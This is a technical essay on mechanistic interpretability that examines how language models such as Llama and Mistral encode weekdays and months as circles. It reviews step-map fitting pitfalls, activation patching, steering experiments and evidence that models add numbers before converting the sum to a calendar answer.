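The main danger of the step map is that it can fit points in an arbitrary order. If seven points are in general position, subtracting their mean gives seven vectors that span six dimensions, and their only linear relation is that they sum to zero. Sending each vector to the next, and the last to the first, preserves this relation because the vectors still sum to zero. So an exact linear map exists whatever the order, and applying it seven times returns every centred point to its start.

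Tu and colleagues give the general rule: an exact map exists if and only if every combination of inputs that adds up to zero also gives zero for the outputs. When the inputs are linearly independent, this is always true. *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) writes such a map as a companion matrix, which simply moves each vector to the next place in the list and expresses the last one as a combination of the others. For the seven offsets of the week, that last expression is

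$$d_7=-(d_1+d_2+\dots+d_6),$$

and the eigenvalues are the solutions of

$$\lambda^6+\lambda^5+\lambda^4+\lambda^3+\lambda^2+\lambda+1=0.$$

The eigenvalues are the six complex seventh roots of 1, at ±51.4, ±102.9 and ±154.3 degrees. The equation doesn't involve the activations, so seven dog breeds in alphabetical order would give the same eigenvalues as the days of the week.

The same problem has come up in dynamic mode decomposition. Chen and others showed that subtracting the mean from full-rank data forces the method to return frequencies that don't depend on the data. Hirsh and colleagues reply that data from a simple linear process have low rank, so the problem doesn't arise. But noise raises the rank, so they recommend first reducing the data to the number of dimensions the signal occupies.

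Theory can also predict exact maps, but this doesn't make them more informative. *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization* (Du, He and Su, 2026) analyses a simplified model of training in which the final activations and the unembeddings can take any values within a size limit. If the correct predictions have a cyclic symmetry, as for days and months, then in the best solution the dot product between two items depends only on the number of steps between them. Moving every item one step along then preserves all dot products, so an exact orthogonal step map exists. If the items are interchangeable, as colours might be in answers about people's favourites, the unembeddings form a simplex, with equal dot products between all pairs of different items. An exact orthogonal step map then exists for every possible order.

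Three requirements make the fit informative. The first is a low dimension. A map with a constant term in $r$ dimensions can fit $r+1$ transitions exactly, so the fit needs clearly more transitions than that. With one day left out, the week has five transitions between known days. A four-dimensional fit would be perfect for any data, while a two-dimensional fit has six parameters for ten equations.

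Holding out an item tests whether the map has learned a rule. For example, we can leave out Thursday, fit the map to the five steps from Friday round to Wednesday, and apply it to Wednesday. On a flat circle, the prediction lands exactly on Thursday. In a simplex, an unrestricted fit in all available dimensions reproduces the five known steps perfectly, but its prediction is the average of Saturday, Sunday, Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and all five are closer to the prediction than Thursday is. The plane also has to be computed without Thursday, or information about Thursday's position leaks into the test.

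Finally, the calendar order should predict held-out days better than shuffled orders do. On a perfect heptagon, two other orders predict equally well, so the p-value from prediction error alone can't fall below 3/360, or 0.008. Their eigenvalues distinguish them from the calendar order, with rotations of 102.9 and 154.3 degrees per step instead of 51.4.

### A procedure

The steps below start with the explanations that are easiest to test. Some of the steps have precedents in published studies, and the rest are new proposals.

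1. Record each item at its own token in matched contexts and average over many prompts. Gupta and colleagues matched contexts in this way for the weekdays.
2. Measure every transition twice, on separate prompts, and stop if the two measurements disagree. Zhou and Sonthalia and colleagues tested transitions across contexts. Using the agreement to correct the lag profile for noise is a new proposal.
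3. Compute the leave-one-out score and the lengths of the offsets. The score is standard. For a cycle, the new proposal is to compute it with and without the pair that closes the cycle.
4. Compute the lag profile in the full space and in the leading plane, and report the plane's share of the variance. For cycles, repeat this with longer steps. Using the profile for classification is a new proposal.
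5. Fit the step map with a constant term in a few dimensions, leaving out each item in turn, and measure the prediction error for the missing item. Juan and colleagues tested their map for numbers on held-out values.
6. Read the eigenvalues and compare their angles with those expected, such as 360 degrees divided by the number of items in the cycle. Fluid dynamicists read eigenvalues routinely, but using them to classify concept offsets is a new proposal.
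7. Repeat the fit with shuffled orders. Hu and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark, and Tiblias and colleagues all used shuffled labels as controls for other kinds of fit.

For long sequences, researchers can add the comparison of candidate shapes by stress, which is already an established method.

The table gives the expected results without noise. The cyclic cases and the unordered set each have seven items and two scores, the first using all seven pairs and the second leaving out the closing pair.

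| Structure | Leave-one-out score | Lag profile (1, 2, 3 steps) | Eigenvalues | Commonest confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, equal steps | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Shrinking steps, which only lengths reveal |
| Straight line, steps shrinking by a fixed ratio | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | One real value below 1 | Equal steps with noise |
| Line bent evenly into a half-circle, 9° per step | 0.56 | 0.99, 0.95, 0.89 | Pair at ±9° | A noisy straight line |
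| Line with an odd–even gap as large as the step | 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 and −1 | No structure, if one checks only consecutive offsets |
| Helix with period 10, equal advance and radius | 0.85 | 0.95, 0.81, 0.64 | 1 and a pair at ±36° | A noisy line, or a bent one if the sequence is short |
| Days on a flat circle | −1, then −0.58 | 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 | Pair at ±51.4° | An unordered set, if one looks only at the score |
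| Days with harmonics of 60, 25 and 15% | −1, then −0.65 | −0.23, −0.18, −0.09 | Pairs at ±51.4°, ±102.9° and ±154.3° | An unordered set with some noise |
| Unordered set | −1, then −0.64 | −0.50, 0, 0 | The same three pairs in six dimensions, for any order | Pure noise, unless each transition is measured twice |

### Days, numbers and an unordered set

Gupta and colleagues measured uneven gaps between the days in Llama-3.1-8B, the widest of which is 59.8 degrees. A constant turn of 51.4 degrees would therefore miss the next day by at most 8.4 degrees. On a circle of radius 1, this is an error of 0.15, about a sixth of a step. The fit in the plane should be good but not perfect, with a pair of eigenvalues at angles close to ±51 degrees. A much smaller error would be a reason to suspect that the fit used too many dimensions. The strength of the higher harmonics determines whether the full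 space looks like a circle or an unordered set, so the profile for three-day steps and the prediction of held-out days matter most.

For the numbers from 0 to 99, the formula of Kantamneni and Tegmark implies eight eigenvalues. The linear part gives 1, the period of 2 gives −1, and the periods of 5, 10 and 100 give pairs at 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees. A step map in eight dimensions has 72 parameters including the constant, and the 99 transitions give 792 equations, which leaves plenty for held-out tests. The numbers from 1 to 9 give only eight transitions, so a map in eight dimensions would fit any data perfectly.

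Seven dog breeds in alphabetical order make a control for both. If their vectors form a simplex, each transition is consistent across prompts, and the leave-one-out score on the closed list is −1, as for the days. A step map in six dimensions fits perfectly and rotates by exact multiples of 51.4 degrees. But the map can't predict a breed left out of the fit, and all 360 orders do equally badly.

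## Whether the model uses the circle

A lag profile or a step map describes how a model's activations for the days relate to one another, but neither shows that the model uses this arrangement to answer questions, since co-occurrence statistics alone can put words on a circle. GPT-2 has weekday and month circles, but *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* reports that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, which is about chance level. To find out whether a model uses a circle, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the answer changes to match.

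### Writing another day onto the circle

The questions had the form "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Neither model could solve the same problems written in modular arithmetic notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

The researchers used activation patching, which overwrites an activation while the model runs and measures the effect on the output. They took the activations at the token for the day, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map from these to a circle with the days spaced at equal angles. To change Monday to Thursday, they moved the activation to Thursday's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. The position on the circle was then the only information about the starting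 day that later layers could get from that token's activation at that layer.

They made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months, and compared the results with those of replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt about the other day. In early layers, writing on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. It usually worked better than replacing the five components, but that comparison is biased towards the circle, because replacing only those components left the rest of the activation in place, where traces of the old day could remain. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

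Intervening on the model also works with a plane found without fitting a circle to these questions. In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening on the fitted circle left the new answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) 2.58 above the old answer's on average. With the weekday plane found by the sparse autoencoder, the difference was 2.01. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a difference of 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect.

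These experiments show that the plane encodes the day, but not that the model finds "two days later" by rotating around the circle. A rotation through a whole number of steps changes one day into another, so a model that recognised seven separate points and looked up an answer for each would respond the same way. The researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, but a lookup over seven wedge-shaped regions would produce that result too.

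The wrong answers are hard to reconcile with an accurate rotation. "Seven days from Monday" is a full turn and should lead back to Monday, but Mistral got all seven questions of this kind wrong and Llama got three wrong.

After the researchers subtracted everything they could predict from the day and the number separately, the answers also formed a circle at the last token in layer 25 of Mistral. The researchers suggested that the model might use the "clock" algorithm, which represents both inputs as angles and adds them. Small networks trained only on modular addition use this algorithm.

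### Six plus August is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* looked for such an algorithm in Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition instead. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers.

The researchers first located the step where the model combines the two inputs. They searched the last token's activations for small subspaces where substituting a value from another prompt would change only the starting month, only the number of months, or only the answer. Just before the MLP of layer 18 (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), swapping either input in the calendar and clock questions succeeded 93 to 99% of the time. Just after it, those swaps worked much less well, but swapping the answer succeeded 85 to 98% of the time.

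If the model rotated the weekday circle to get the answer, there should be a circle at this token and layer. Probes detected a circle at the day's token throughout the network, but didn't reliably detect a circle of answers at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between different kinds of question. When the researchers inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18, the model tended to answer February. This worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Inserting the activation for "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

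Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March and share a point on a circle of twelve months. But inserting their layer 18 activations into addition problems gave the numbers 3 and 15, so the activations hold more than a position on the month circle. When the model got a month question wrong, the inserted activation still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases, so many errors arise in converting the sum to a month.

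In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, perform most of this computation. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 16 neurons that matter for months and the 15 that matter for weekdays are all among the 28. They respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, similar to those of the number helix, and none has a period of 7 or 12.

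The pattern of errors also suggests addition. A model that turned a circle would find "four months after November" as easy as "four months after January". Llama's accuracy depends heavily on whether the sum runs past the end of the cycle:

| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the first cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| In the second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| In the third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

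Larger sums tend to involve larger numbers, which might be harder for any method, so this is weaker evidence than the patching.

Weekdays are the least settled case, perhaps because people don't agree on which day comes first. Moving activations between addition and weekday questions worked best when Monday counted as 5, whereas steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they didn't examine how the model converts a sum of 14 into February.

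### Three stages of one calculation

The two sets of results mostly concern different tokens and layers, and they fit together as stages of one calculation:

| Stage | Token | Layers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the starting day or month | The day or month itself | Up to about 15–17 | Circle in calendar order |
| Adding the number | Last token of the prompt | 18 | Numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
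| Giving the answer | Last token of the prompt | From about 22–25 | Circle in calendar order |

Steering experiments by Gupta and colleagues support this timetable. On weekday questions in Llama-3.1-8B, changing the day at its own token produced the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Changes at the last token had no effect before layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31.

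The results conflict over the clock algorithm. The circle of answers in Mistral's layer 25 seemed to be slight evidence for it, but converting a sum such as 14 into February could produce the same circle. The evidence for base-10 addition comes only from Llama-3.1-8B, so Mistral may work differently.

An offset test on these questions can therefore give different results at different points in the network. At the day's token, the offset between neighbouring days should turn by about a seventh of a circle per step. At the last token in layer 18, shifting the starting day by one changes the sum by one, so the offset should look like a step between numbers.

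### Steering along the fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model at the last of these stages, in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. They had fitted a closed curve through the average activations for each answer. To steer from Monday to Thursday, for example, they replaced the last token's activation with each of 50 points in turn, either along that curve or along a straight line between the two days.

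The most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and then Thursday along the curve. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The geometry of a circle explains much of this. On a regular circle of days, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 radii from the centre, so it isn't close to any day. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 radii from the centre, so the line is almost the same as the curve for a single step.

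Wurgaft's team measured how natural the outputs were by adding up their distances from a curve through the model's ordinary answers. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering along straight lines. For months, the totals were 0.36 and 1.09. Steering along the curve had a similar advantage for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday by construction, so the answers will appear in order as long as each average produces its own day. Second, steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Losing the rest of the activation may have caused some of the unnatural outputs.

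A reverse experiment avoids the first weakness. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a sequence of natural outputs and used an optimiser to search for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the activation curve with an $R^2$ of 0.77 for days and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the bend in the activations matters for the output. But by layer 28 the model has largely computed its answer, and they leave steering the intermediate steps to future work.

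### Seven places or a continuous ring

The fitted curve has points at every angle, including those between two days. If the circle is continuous, a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday should represent something, such as late Monday or uncertainty between the two days. Gupta and colleagues tested this and concluded that the weekday circle consists of seven separate places.

They steered in equal steps around the curve, as in the earlier work, but started at the weekday token in layer 2, using sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." The output changed little near each day and quickly in between, like a staircase with seven steps. Steering at layer 28 produced a smoother change. They explain that such a late change passes almost directly into the output probabilities, whereas after an early change the remaining layers can suppress some differences and amplify others. The staircase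 also appeared with the arithmetic questions from the earlier study, so the choice of sentence doesn't explain the disagreement.

They also measured how strongly a tiny change at layer 2 affects the activation at the end of the sentence in a late layer. This sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. The minima extended towards the centre and beyond the circle, like the spokes of a wheel. The table compares the sensitivity between days with the sensitivity at the days themselves:

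| Model | Changes in any direction | Changes along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 times | 3.71 times |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 times | 6.68 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 times | 1.34 times |

The staircase reflects the large differences along the curve. The differences in overall sensitivity are much smaller, and in GPT-2 XL they almost vanish.

The model hardly uses the gaps between weekdays on the circle to represent time of day. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the weekday plane. The researchers then had the model predict an hour, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the weekday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change off the circle, in the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.1 hours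 later or 1.8 hours earlier.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", didn't fill the gaps either. The activations at the end of the sentence stayed near the spoke of one day or the other, and moved inwards along it as the odds became more even, to a radius 21 to 27% smaller. Averaging the activations from both spokes would put a point between the two days, where few individual activations lie. The pattern was clearest for days two or three apart, because the spokes of adjacent days are too close to separate cleanly. Activations from ordinary web text also formed seven clusters after the researchers removed the shift due to context.

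Gupta and colleagues are cautious about what the sensitivity results show, and they do not dismiss the circle as an artefact. The high values between days might be specific to how they drew the curve, and low sensitivity may not reliably mark the regions that a model normally uses. The scores for the weekday names account for a substantial part of the pattern, though some of it remained when the researchers excluded those scores. They studied only one concept, which has seven distinct values, and suggest colour as a test of a concept that varies continuously.

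The dispute matters more for steering than for offset tests, which need only the points for the seven days. We can't expect steering halfway from Monday to Tuesday to produce Monday night.

### When the prompt changes the order

All of these tests take the calendar order for granted. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, declared a different one. Their prompts described a redefined calendar, listed the days in a scrambled order and asked, for instance, what comes one step after Monday. They averaged the activations at the last token before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the network. Then they computed the rank correlation between the distances among the days and the number of steps separating them in each order:

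| Model | Order in the prompt | Calendar order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |

In the two largest models, the new order almost completely replaced the calendar order at this token. Months and clock hours gave similar results in Gemma-31B. The smaller models varied, and Qwen-9B mostly kept the calendar order.

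The day's own token still carried the calendar order, even in Gemma-31B. The scrambled order became dominant only towards the end of the sentence. By contrast, when Llama learned a scrambled ring from examples, the two leading components still followed the calendar order. David and Fomin suggest their result differs because they stated the order as a rule and read the activations at the end of the prompt.

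They also replaced the activation of the day in the question with another day's activation. Gemma-31B then gave the successor of the substituted day every time, following the scrambled order under the scrambled calendar and the usual order under the normal one, so the activation supplies the day and the context supplies the order. Because the researchers replaced the whole activation, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the circle to find the successor, and they acknowledge that it doesn't identify which directions matter.

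An offset test can miss a perfect circle if the researcher assumes the wrong order. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle in the prompt's order, but the researcher computes offsets in calendar order. Averaged over all scrambled orders, the cosine between consecutive offsets, which share a day, is −0.44. For two offsets with no day in common, the average is 0, because swapping the ends of one offset reverses the cosine's sign and the values cancel. The average lag profile is therefore −0.44, 0, 0, almost the same as the −0.50, 0, 0 of an unordered set.

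A researcher should therefore compute the profile for both orders whenever the prompt states one, and report which token the activations come from. The prompt can also determine whether the sequence closes into a circle. When David and Fomin listed the scrambled days without saying that the last leads back to the first, the distance between the first and last days in Gemma-31B was 2.09 times the typical distance between neighbours. Adding that statement reduced the ratio to 1.09.

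### Steering to the next day

The usual steering vector, a mean offset, can't work for "next day" because the seven offsets sum to zero. Leaving out the step from Sunday to Monday is worse, because the mean of the other six offsets is one sixth of the step from Monday back to Sunday. An engineer who rescales this vector to the length of a normal step, as is common in steering, and adds it to Monday will get Sunday instead of Tuesday.

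A vector for a single transition doesn't cancel out. Gupta and colleagues steer the model by adding the difference between two days' average activations, which changed the answer about 70% of the time in early layers. Each transition needs its own vector, so one has to know which day the prompt mentions to choose the right one.

A turn in the plane uses the same rule for every day. If $P$ projects onto the plane of the circle, $R$ turns that plane through 51.4 degrees and $c$ is the centre, the new activation is

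$$x'=x+(R-I)\,P\,(x-c).$$

The centre moves with the context. If the context shifts the whole circle by $s$ within the plane and the engineer uses the old centre, the result is off by $(R-I)s$, which is 0.87 times as long as $s$. The scatter of the web excerpts before and after matching the contexts implies a typical shift of about 0.61 radii. The error would then be about 0.53 radii, more than half the distance to the next day. Running the same prompt with all seven days and averaging the results gives the correct centre.

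The rotation also leaves the higher harmonics encoding the old day. Writing the new day onto the circle avoided this by averaging out everything outside the plane, but that also erases whatever else the token's activation contains. A less destructive option is to rotate each harmonic by its own angle and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.
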